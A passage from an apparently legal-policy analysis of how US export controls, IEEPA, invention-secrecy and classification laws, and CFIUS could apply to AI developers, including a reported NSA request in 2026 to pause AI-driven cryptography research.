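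The rule considerably extends BIS's power over remote computing, and Wiley's lawyers say it materially narrows the agency's old position without entirely overturning it. But it still applies only when an American item is in a foreign country. When the user in Lyon sends a prompt to a model running in Virginia, no exported chip is put to a new use. The rule therefore does little to support the theory behind the June letter, and a developer can cite it as a sign that BIS needs a physical item to regulate remote access. BIS would answer that it was closing a loophole in its chip controls and had no reason to decide what counts as exporting a model.

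BIS may not stay within those limits. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains contestable assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers, which suggests the agency is willing to reinterpret its older rules. The more immediate problem for developers that run models on chips abroad is that the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. A Chinese company that heavily uses a model hosted in Singapore arguably has indirect access to the chips. These developers should find out who ultimately owns their large customers.

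### How a rule about foreigners stopped American users

Export controls gave Commerce no authority over American citizens using Fable in the United States. Anthropic cut them off too because it could not tell them apart from foreign nationals in the country. An IP address gives a rough location and a credit card gives a billing address, but neither shows citizenship or permanent residency.

Imperfect checks would have been expensive. If a developer had a million US accounts, 50,000 of them belonging to foreign nationals, a check that wrongly passed one foreign national in a hundred would let in 500. At the basic civil penalty of $300,000 for each, the developer could owe $150 million, and more if BIS treated every prompt as a separate violation. Shutting the service down for a few weeks can look cheaper, especially if the developer expects to settle the matter quickly. Reddie suggests that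 a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because it meant the order affected every American customer.

A developer that can verify nationality does not face the same choice. It could ask users for a passport or permanent-resident card, or start with business customers that already record their employees' citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need such controls. With them in place, a developer could obey a letter like the one of June 12 and keep most of its American business. The controls would also mean collecting identity documents from people who only want help with routine tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, and some would refuse.

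If a developer relies on foreign engineers to keep the service running and the order bars them from the model, the developer may have to shut the service down even for customers it has verified as American. The June 26 exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees was therefore as important as the list of approved partners.

Commerce can avoid the domestic shutdown by writing a narrower order. If the order restricts only users abroad, the developer can block foreign internet addresses, although some people will disguise their location and Americans traveling abroad will lose access. If it restricts only the weights, ordinary customers' access doesn't change. If it restricts only certain answers, everyone can keep using the model as long as the filters work. Each of these orders would also be easier to defend in court than the one Commerce sent.

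## Using emergency economic powers against transactions with a foreign interest

In the dispute over Fable 5, Commerce had to treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export. IEEPA does not require an export, but it does require a foreign interest in the property involved, so it gives the president little power over business between Americans.

### From a foreign threat to a blocked account

The president must first identify an unusual and extraordinary threat and then declare a national emergency over it. Section 1701 requires the threat to have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The section is reproduced in *International Emergency Economic Powers*, from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most US sanctions. The president may use the powers only to deal with the declared threat, so an emergency over drug smuggling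 would not support an order about AI.

However, presidents have also applied old emergency declarations to new problems. Bullock and colleagues note that in his 2023 order on AI, President Biden relied on a 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks to direct Commerce to make cloud companies check their foreign customers. Presidents can also declare a new emergency without much difficulty. By Bullock and colleagues' count, IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

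Section 1702(a)(1) sets out the available measures. Subparagraph (A) covers foreign exchange, imports and exports of currency or securities, and, as CustomsMobile's *Presidential authorities* shows, bank transfers that "involve any interest" of a foreign country or its nationals. Subparagraph (B) is broader. It lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing in property in which there is a foreign interest, from "acquisition" to "exercising any right, power, or privilege". In the Supreme Court's tariff case, Justice Elena Kagan multiplied the nine verbs by the eleven kinds of dealing to get 99 possible actions. The person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction.

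In 2001 Congress added the power to "block during the pendency of an investigation", according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Presidential authorities*. Treasury can therefore freeze a foreign customer's dealings with a developer while still gathering evidence. If the developer or the customer sues, section 1702(c), reprinted by the legal site OpenJurist, lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone.

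Freezing property does not transfer ownership. Congress based IEEPA on a wartime law that let the government take title to foreign property, but left out that power in 1977. The 2001 amendments restored a narrow version for use when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. President George W. Bush used it in March 2003 to confiscate Iraqi government funds. The power applies to foreigners involved in the hostilities or the attack, so it does not let the president confiscate an American developer's models.

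Under section 202(d) of the National Emergencies Act (50 U.S.C. 1622(d)), an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents usually publish one, and the first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in effect when the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026.

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Federal Register published that figure in January 2025, and it still applies because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. A developer that kept serving a blocked customer could owe up to $12 million under a $6 million contract, or up to $377,700 for a $240 subscription. For willful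 violations, the sanctions rules posted on CustomsMobile set the same maximum fine and prison term as the export-control law.

### What the tariff ruling left in place

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, citing drug trafficking. He then imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner, citing trade deficits. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in section 1702(a)(1)(B). On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources* that those words do not authorize tariffs.

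Besides the lack of any revenue-raising power among IEEPA's verbs, Chief Justice Roberts gave two main reasons that all six justices in the majority accepted. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. And IEEPA uses the same verb for exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Only this part of the reasoning binds lower courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The justices divided three ways over the major questions doctrine:

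| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the government fails it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court does not need it, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign-affairs statutes, and Congress was clear enough anyway |

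Two justices in the first group understand the doctrine differently. Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks it requires Congress to speak clearly before giving away a major power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett regards it as part of reading a text in context and would accept less obvious signs of what Congress meant.

A developer that sues over an order to cut off foreign customers should therefore base its case on the text of IEEPA rather than on the major questions doctrine. A textual argument could win votes from both halves of the *Learning Resources* majority. At most three justices have been willing to apply the doctrine against an IEEPA order, and they might not do so where the president has some constitutional authority over foreign affairs.

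The ruling does little to weaken the power to block transactions. Roberts described the statute's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". His examples were a ban on diamonds from insurgents in Sierra Leone and a ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kagan thought the verbs would cover even import quotas. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

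The president could still forbid developers from selling model access to named foreign customers, or require a licence for such sales. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. That condition raises no revenue, so it avoids the problem that defeated the tariffs. It would probably survive a legal challenge if it covered only foreign sales. If officials used it to delay a model's release at home, the developer could argue that they were using a foreign-commerce statute to regulate domestic business.

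*Learning Resources* also makes it harder for the government to claim powers beyond IEEPA's text. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found that IEEPA did not authorize President Carter to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The 2026 majority called that case "exceedingly narrow". Government lawyers can no longer expect much help from it if none of the verbs in IEEPA covers an AI order.

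### The exemption for information

Section 1702(b)(3), known as the Berman Amendment, denies the president authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. Congress added it in 1988 with a list that included publications, films, photographs and tapes, and rewrote it in 1994 to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The legal reference site PolicyRisk lists books, films, artworks and news feeds as examples from the current text. A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

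Courts tested these provisions in 2020, after President Trump ordered restrictions on the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Carl Nichols, a federal district judge in Washington, blocked a ban on new downloads hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating business deals, such as the app's distribution, and not what people posted. Nichols thought this was the indirect regulation Congress had ruled out, because the purpose was to stop Americans using TikTok to share videos, photographs and messages. In *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by TikTok creators, a federal judge in Pennsylvania also found that the restrictions probably violated the exemption.

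In the WeChat case, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco relied instead on the First Amendment, since many Chinese-speaking users had no real substitute for the app and the government had little evidence that a complete ban was necessary. All these rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the orders in 2021 before any appeals court had decided how far the exemption reaches. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a later statute that required TikTok's sale or closure. That decision weakens First Amendment claims like the WeChat users', but it did not involve IEEPA and so does not affect Nichols's reading of the exemption.

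A model's answers are the part of an AI service that fits the exemption most easily. An essay or a translation is information in the ordinary sense, and a ban on foreign subscriptions would stop people from receiving it, much as the download ban would have done with videos. Legion Legaltech made this argument in its June 2026 lawsuit over Fable, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as arguable.

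Treasury can reply that its sanctions rules limit the exemption to material that already exists, and that a customer who asks a model for an answer is buying a writing service because the model writes the answer only after the request. The statute contains no such limit, though, and since *Loper Bright* a court need not defer to Treasury's reading. The developer has the better argument for ordinary text. Its argument is much weaker when the model works as an agent, for example by logging in to a customer's network and repairing software, because the customer is then paying for work rather than for something to read.

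Source code falls somewhere between a publication and a product. People read and learn from it, and Bullock and colleagues note that courts have treated it as protected expression, including in the 1990s disputes over exports of encryption software. A tutorial with sample code looks like a publication, while a finished program that a foreign company installs to run its warehouse looks like a product, even if the file also contains readable code.

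Model weights fit the exemption least well. Bullock and colleagues call it an open question whether weights qualify, but in discussing the First Amendment they note that weights are instructions to a computer and that humans cannot read them. A developer could answer that a film file is also unreadable without a machine, but the comparison is imperfect because a film file reproduces a particular work for someone to watch, while weights let the recipient operate a system that produces new material. A court would more likely treat a sale of weights as a sale of software.

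According to PolicyRisk's summary, the exemption for information does not cover exports that the espionage laws prohibit, or materials controlled under sections 4604 and 4605 of title 50 to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. The government invoked the espionage exception against TikTok, but Judge Nichols found it implausible that the exception covered users' videos and photographs.

The exception for export-controlled materials still cites sections 4604 and 4605, according to Counsel Stack, although Congress repealed them in 2018 when it passed the current export-control law. The government would ask a court to read those citations as referring to the new law. The developer would answer that judges cannot repair a statute to enlarge the president's power. Even on the government's reading, the item must be controlled for export. BIS deleted the only list entry for model weights in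 November 2026, so the government would have to rely on an individual licence requirement or some other control.

### Existing orders that touch AI

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk and involve technology or services from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. The restrictions on TikTok and WeChat relied on this emergency.

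Commerce could use the order against a Chinese developer's AI service in American networks, subject to the exemption for information. The order is poorly suited to restricting an American developer's foreign sales because, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, it concerns imports and requires officials to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. The essay still treated the order as a possible, though weak, basis for the Fable directive in June 2026. The emergency comes up for renewal each May, so anyone relying on it should check the latest notice in the Federal Register.

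BIS proposed the customer-identification rule for cloud companies on January 29, 2024, but as far as is publicly known, never finalized it. The rule would have required American providers of rented computing power to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records about them and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign transaction that could result in the training of a powerful model usable for cyberattacks.

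President Trump's revocation of the 2023 AI order removed the instruction to require those training reports. It left in place his January 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers, so BIS could still finalize the customer identification half of the proposed rule. For now, the proposal imposes no duties, and BIS's November 2026 chip rule does not require a general identity check either.

Limits on outbound investment, meaning American money going into foreign companies, have gone furthest. They affect a developer that wants to buy into a Chinese laboratory, not one raising money from abroad. President Biden declared the underlying emergency in August 2023. Treasury issued the final rule on October 28, 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty*, and the rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It bans some investments in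 Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to notify Treasury of others. One trigger for a ban on an AI investment is a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 reporting order.

Congress has since added provisions on prohibiting and reporting such investments to the Defense Production Act chapter of the U.S. Code, as PolicyRisk's list of the chapter's contents shows. These should make the controls less dependent on yearly renewal of the national emergency. Investors should treat the 2024 rule as binding until Treasury replaces it.

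### A developer with a foreign investor

Suppose a developer in Denver trains its models in its own data centre in Iowa. It earns $4 billion a year from American customers and $1 billion from customers abroad. A foreign investment fund owns 8% of its shares, and a laboratory in the fund's home country has a $6 million contract to use the developer's best model. The president finds that that foreign country's government is using American models to prepare cyberattacks, declares an emergency, and blocks all property interests of the fund and the laboratory. The order also bars providing AI services to the country's other nationals.

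| Dealing | Foreign interest | Could the president block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's shares, dividends and votes | The fund owns the shares | Yes |
| The fund's next investment | The money is the fund's | Yes |
| The laboratory's contract | Its right to the service, and its payments | Probably, though the developer could invoke the exemption for information |
| A paid account held by one of the country's citizens in Boston | The subscription | Probably, with the same objection |
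| Chips pledged to a foreign bank as security for a loan | The bank's claim on the chips | Yes, if the order covers the bank |
| Training on chips the developer owns outright | None, apart from the fund's 8% stake | Very unlikely |
| A Texas hospital's subscription | None, apart from the fund's 8% stake | Very unlikely |

IEEPA goes further than export controls in the case of the Boston account. Under export controls, Commerce would have to prove that the customer received technology or source code. IEEPA requires only that a foreign national have an interest in the subscription, and it makes no exception for permanent residents. The laboratory and the fund are easy to identify, but an order covering every national of a country might lead the developer to shut out Americans too, as Anthropic did in June.

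OFAC already restricts certain cloud-based services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The essay calls IEEPA an even shakier basis than export controls for the Fable directive. That view is persuasive for an order against every foreigner, but IEEPA is probably the better choice for an order against one foreign laboratory that is misusing a model, because the government can show both a foreign threat and a foreign interest without stretching the meaning of "export".

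To reach the training runs and the Texas hospital, the government would have to argue that the fund has an interest in everything the developer owns. The statute uses the phrase "any interest", and Treasury's sanctions rules define "interest" to include indirect interests. The government could also cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity held legal title to its money, but the court looked at who stood to benefit and found that foreigners did.

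Unlike the charity, which raised money to spend abroad, the developer sells services to a hospital in Texas for the benefit of shareholders who are overwhelmingly American. Under ordinary company law, shareholders own shares, not the company's computers or contracts. If an 8% foreign stake were enough, a single foreign-owned share would be too, and the president could regulate almost any listed company in the country during an emergency. Justices who disagree about the major questions doctrine could still agree to reject that reading.

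Treasury's 50 percent rule also helps the developer. It automatically blocks a company when blocked persons together own at least half of it, and the Denver company is far below that line. But if one blocked fund owned 30% and another 25%, the whole company would be frozen, including its domestic contracts, until it obtained a licence or the ownership changed. A developer with several large foreign shareholders should therefore add up their stakes before an emergency. CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investment, is responsible for reviewing or undoing the investments themselves.

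The president could still slow the Iowa training runs, without having any power over them directly, by blocking the fund's investment. If the fund had promised $2 billion toward a $5 billion expansion of the data centre, the developer would have to find 40% of the money elsewhere.

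## Keeping AI discoveries and research secret

IEEPA exempts information, so it does little to help the government keep an American discovery secret. By late 2026, officials wanted such help because AI models were finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked developers to stop looking for more weaknesses.

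The main statute for keeping private inventions secret is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181 to 188), which works through patent applications. Officials can also classify information linked to the government, or use the Atomic Energy Act for information about nuclear technology.

### From patent application to secrecy order

The Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after the inventor files it. The Act gives defense agencies a chance to intervene first:

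1. Patent Office staff screen applications and show defense agencies any whose publication might harm national security. A former commissioner, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), said that only a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees handle its duties under the Act.
2. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure of the invention. The Patent Office cannot overrule the agency.
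3. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. It continues to examine the application until it can say whether the invention would otherwise qualify.
4. The applicant can ask for permission to tell particular people, for a narrower order, or for the order's withdrawal. The Patent Office forwards these petitions to the defense agency for decision, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The applicant can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
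5. The order expires after a year, but the agency can have it renewed a year at a time, without limit, by stating that the national interest still requires it.

The Commissioner chooses among three types of order. The first mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries. The second requires the applicant to handle the invention like other classified material. The third is a general order for all other cases.

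Inventors cannot avoid the system by filing abroad first. Section 184 requires anyone who makes an invention in the United States to get a licence before seeking a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since they filed a US application. An ordinary US application counts as a request for that licence.

Anyone who willfully discloses an invention covered by a secrecy order, or willfully files for a patent abroad without a licence, can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The Patent Office can also treat an invention as abandoned after an unauthorized disclosure, and the owner then loses any claim to compensation.

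Once the Patent Office says that an application would succeed if not for the secrecy order, Section 183 lets the applicant claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention. If the applicant and the agency responsible for the order cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. If an agency valued the loss at $20 million and the developer valued it at $100 million, the agency could pay $15 million and the developer could sue for the other $85 million. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), which concerned an invention for evading radar, a federal appeals court held that such a case could be tried in a closed courtroom. The developer would still have to prove how much the method would have earned if it had not been kept secret.

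### How many orders are in force

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives yearly figures on secrecy orders, obtained from the Patent Office. Orders imposed on private inventors are called "John Doe" orders.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Withdrawn | In force at year's end | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
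| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so even the 356 new secrecy orders it issued in 2024 covered only about one application in 1,700. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of those orders. The NSA sponsored two, after none in the previous four years.

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online analysis that its publisher has evidently updated, lists 102 new secrecy orders for fiscal 2025, 30 removed and 6,543 in force. These figures are consistent with the official 2024 total and suggest that the jump in 2024 did not start a steady climb. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, reports 18 new ones on private inventors in 2025.

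Most orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), but the Act also covers private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. The counts do not show how many orders involve AI. In its report on the 2018 figures, the Federation said the government had not released its criteria, so a developer cannot easily predict which applications will attract attention.

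### Could a developer avoid the Act by not filing?

AI companies can largely avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for patents. No one is required to apply, and the Act does not cover an invention that its owner never describes in an application. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train models can restrict the details to a few employees and use the method for years as a trade secret. The Act gives defense agencies no power to search for it.

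Frontier developers also lose less by not filing for patents than most manufacturers do. An engine's maker needs a patent because a competitor can buy the engine and take it apart, but a customer with remote access to a model sees only its answers, not how it was trained. The main risk is that a rival will discover the same method and patent it, though 35 U.S.C. 273 gives the first developer a defense against an infringement claim if it was using the method commercially at least a year before the rival filed.

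The Act fits mathematical results even less well. A fast way to factor large numbers would break a widely used form of encryption, but American law treats a mathematical method on its own as an abstract idea that nobody can patent. Its discoverer therefore has little reason to file an application. Filing also carries a risk, because a secrecy order could cover everything in the application without the discoverer ever gaining a right to compensation. That right begins only when the Patent Office finds the application acceptable apart from the secrecy order, which it would not.

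A developer that wants a patent without risking a secrecy order can publish its invention first. It can still file in the United States within a year of publishing, and a later secrecy order could not make the published information secret again. But many other countries would refuse a patent because the invention was already public.

These options narrow once a developer has filed a patent application, because section 181 does not provide for a secrecy order to end if the applicant withdraws the application. Developers doing federally funded research also have less choice, since they must normally report inventions to the funding agency and, if they want to keep ownership, file for patents.

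Even a valid secrecy order may achieve less than officials hope. An order on a training method stops the developer from disclosing the method, but probably not from selling access to a model trained with it, since the model's answers would not ordinarily reveal the method. The order also does not bind a rival that makes the same discovery independently.

### Classifying private research

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as cryptology, and an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Officials may not use the order to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

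A model that a developer runs on its own computers and at its own expense may discover a weakness in an encryption system. That finding concerns a listed subject, but the government does not own or control it. If the developer reports the finding to the NSA, the agency receives a copy but does not become the owner.

The NSA can classify its own analysis of the finding, such as a list of the military systems affected. Employees of the developer who receive that analysis need security clearances and must sign agreements not to disclose it. They may then find it hard to publish even the original discovery, because they might reveal something they learned from the analysis. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a dated copy of what it knew before reporting the finding, and by limiting how many of its researchers read the analysis.

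The government can also gain control of research by contract. If the NSA pays a developer to continue the work, the results are information produced for the government, so officials can classify them. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, so a foreign mathematician who made the original discovery could lose access to the later work.

### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

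Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information can be secret even if it has no link to the government. The Act's category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material that fuels weapons and reactors, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so a private physicist's calculations can be secret from the moment they exist, or "born secret", as lawyers call it.

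The Atomic Energy Act also covers inventions that patent law misses because their inventors don't apply for patents. Anyone who invents something useful for producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application in that time. If a developer's model found a better way to enrich uranium, the developer could not legally keep the method from the government as a trade secret.

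A model's answers may therefore contain restricted data, for example if the model works out part of a weapon's design from public physics. A developer that tests its models for nuclear knowledge should first arrange with the Energy Department how to handle the results. But the Act does not cover ciphers, training methods or model weights as such. Mark and Scher treat it as a precedent for a new law to classify sensitive AI research done outside the government, not as an existing power to do so.

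The government's best-known attempt to stop someone from publishing restricted data was *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to run an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The Energy Department saw a draft, said it contained restricted data, and offered to help rewrite it. The government sued after the magazine refused.

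Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He acknowledged that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found Morland's case different because the article was technical rather than historical, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorized the government to ask for an injunction.

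Warren's order lasted about six months. In September another newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article. The case shows that a judge may stop publication of privately assembled technical information, but the order was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and binds no other court.

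An order against publishing AI research would probably be harder to defend. Mark and Scher call such an order a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. The government would also lack a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, which was one of Warren's main reasons for granting the injunction.

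### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between the government and the developers began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

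The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and keep any further research within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the New York Times account. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to a December 6 story carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

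On December 2, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but it did not mention a pause.

According to Reuters, the NSA had by December 6 shared proposed rules with the companies and was considering three measures:

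- government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI;
- a requirement that the NSA see any significant code-breaking results first.

The companies cooperated publicly but did not agree that a pause was wise. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some internet encryption, which posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing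 legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The case for delay is that a published attack helps criminals immediately, while replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the research. That fear supports tighter security at least as well as it supports a pause, since a pause would leave less to steal but would not stop a rival from making its own discoveries.

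The harm from waiting depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those figures are right, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the lead. The pause could also interfere with safety testing, because developers test what a model can do to encryption before releasing it. A sensible arrangement would let those tests continue and restrict who sees the results.

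### Did the NSA invoke a statute?

Everything made public so far points to a government request rather than a legal order, though a confidential order is possible. The companies described consulting the government about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that when Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the developers to act responsibly, he cited commitments they had made in a "White House Accord". Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

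Existing law would support parts of the NSA's plan better than others:

| Aim | Most plausible legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| See results first | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The power to run these surveys sits with Commerce, and it does not delay publication |
| Require clearances | A government research contract | The developer can decline the contract |
| Limit commercial users | Export controls | They do not restrict Americans using a model at home |
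| Keep a finding secret | A secrecy order or classification | The developer has not filed for a patent, and the government does not own the finding |
| Pause private research | None evident | The NSA has no general power to direct private companies |

The government might also turn to 18 U.S.C. 798, an espionage law that makes it a crime to publish classified information about cryptographic systems used by the United States or a foreign government. The section defines "classified" as information that an agency has specifically designated for limited distribution for reasons of national security. It does not expressly require the government to own the information, so the NSA could try to designate a developer's discovery about a cipher that federal agencies use. A court would probably resist a reading that let an agency make it a crime to publish independent mathematics simply by designating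 it. The section also could not justify a pause in research, because it punishes disclosure.

The government's public reassurances would also weaken its case in court. Caputo and colleagues report that on December 2 the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The government could answer that publishing a working method would create such a threat, but it would need evidence about that particular method, because a general concern about AI and encryption would not meet the test for a prior restraint.

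A developer's voluntary promise of secrecy could bring its research under export controls. The Export Administration Regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A developer that normally publishes its mathematics could lose the exemption for a project by agreeing to let the NSA hold back the results. Sharing those results with a foreign colleague might then require an export licence. Agreeing only to notify the NSA before publishing, while keeping the final decision, carries less risk.

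### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had a similar dispute in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing serious work on encryption. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at a coming conference might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own, and the conference went ahead. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required government permission to publish privately developed cryptographic ideas.

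In April 1978 the Patent Office also issued two secrecy orders at the NSA's request. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. The inventors went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government withdrew his order within about two months and Nicolai's later that year. Neither case tested the Act in court, but they showed how hard it was to keep an order in place when the inventor complained publicly.

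The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom objected to what they sent.

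Under the 1981 system, researchers could continue their work and were asked only to share the resulting papers, whereas in 2026 the NSA asked companies to stop the work itself. The NSA also had fewer people to persuade, because the new results came from unreleased models that only a few companies have. Mark and Scher describe an earlier case in which a small group kept a secret. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

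A company's agreement to keep research secret does not bind everyone who has seen the work. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox agreed. John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, obtained a copy that had gone out for review and posted it on the internet.

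## Controlling who may invest in or own a developer

The secrecy laws give the government little control over a private developer's research, but the government has a stronger power over developers that take foreign money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can set conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or make the investor sell.

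The power comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565). Congress exempted section 721 from the Act's expiry date, so CFIUS will keep its authority even if Title I lapses.

### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS has long reviewed deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The U.S. Code defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting the business, whether or not the investor uses that power. The definition sets no minimum shareholding, so an investor with 20% of the shares may have control if it can veto major spending, but may not if it has only an ordinary vote.

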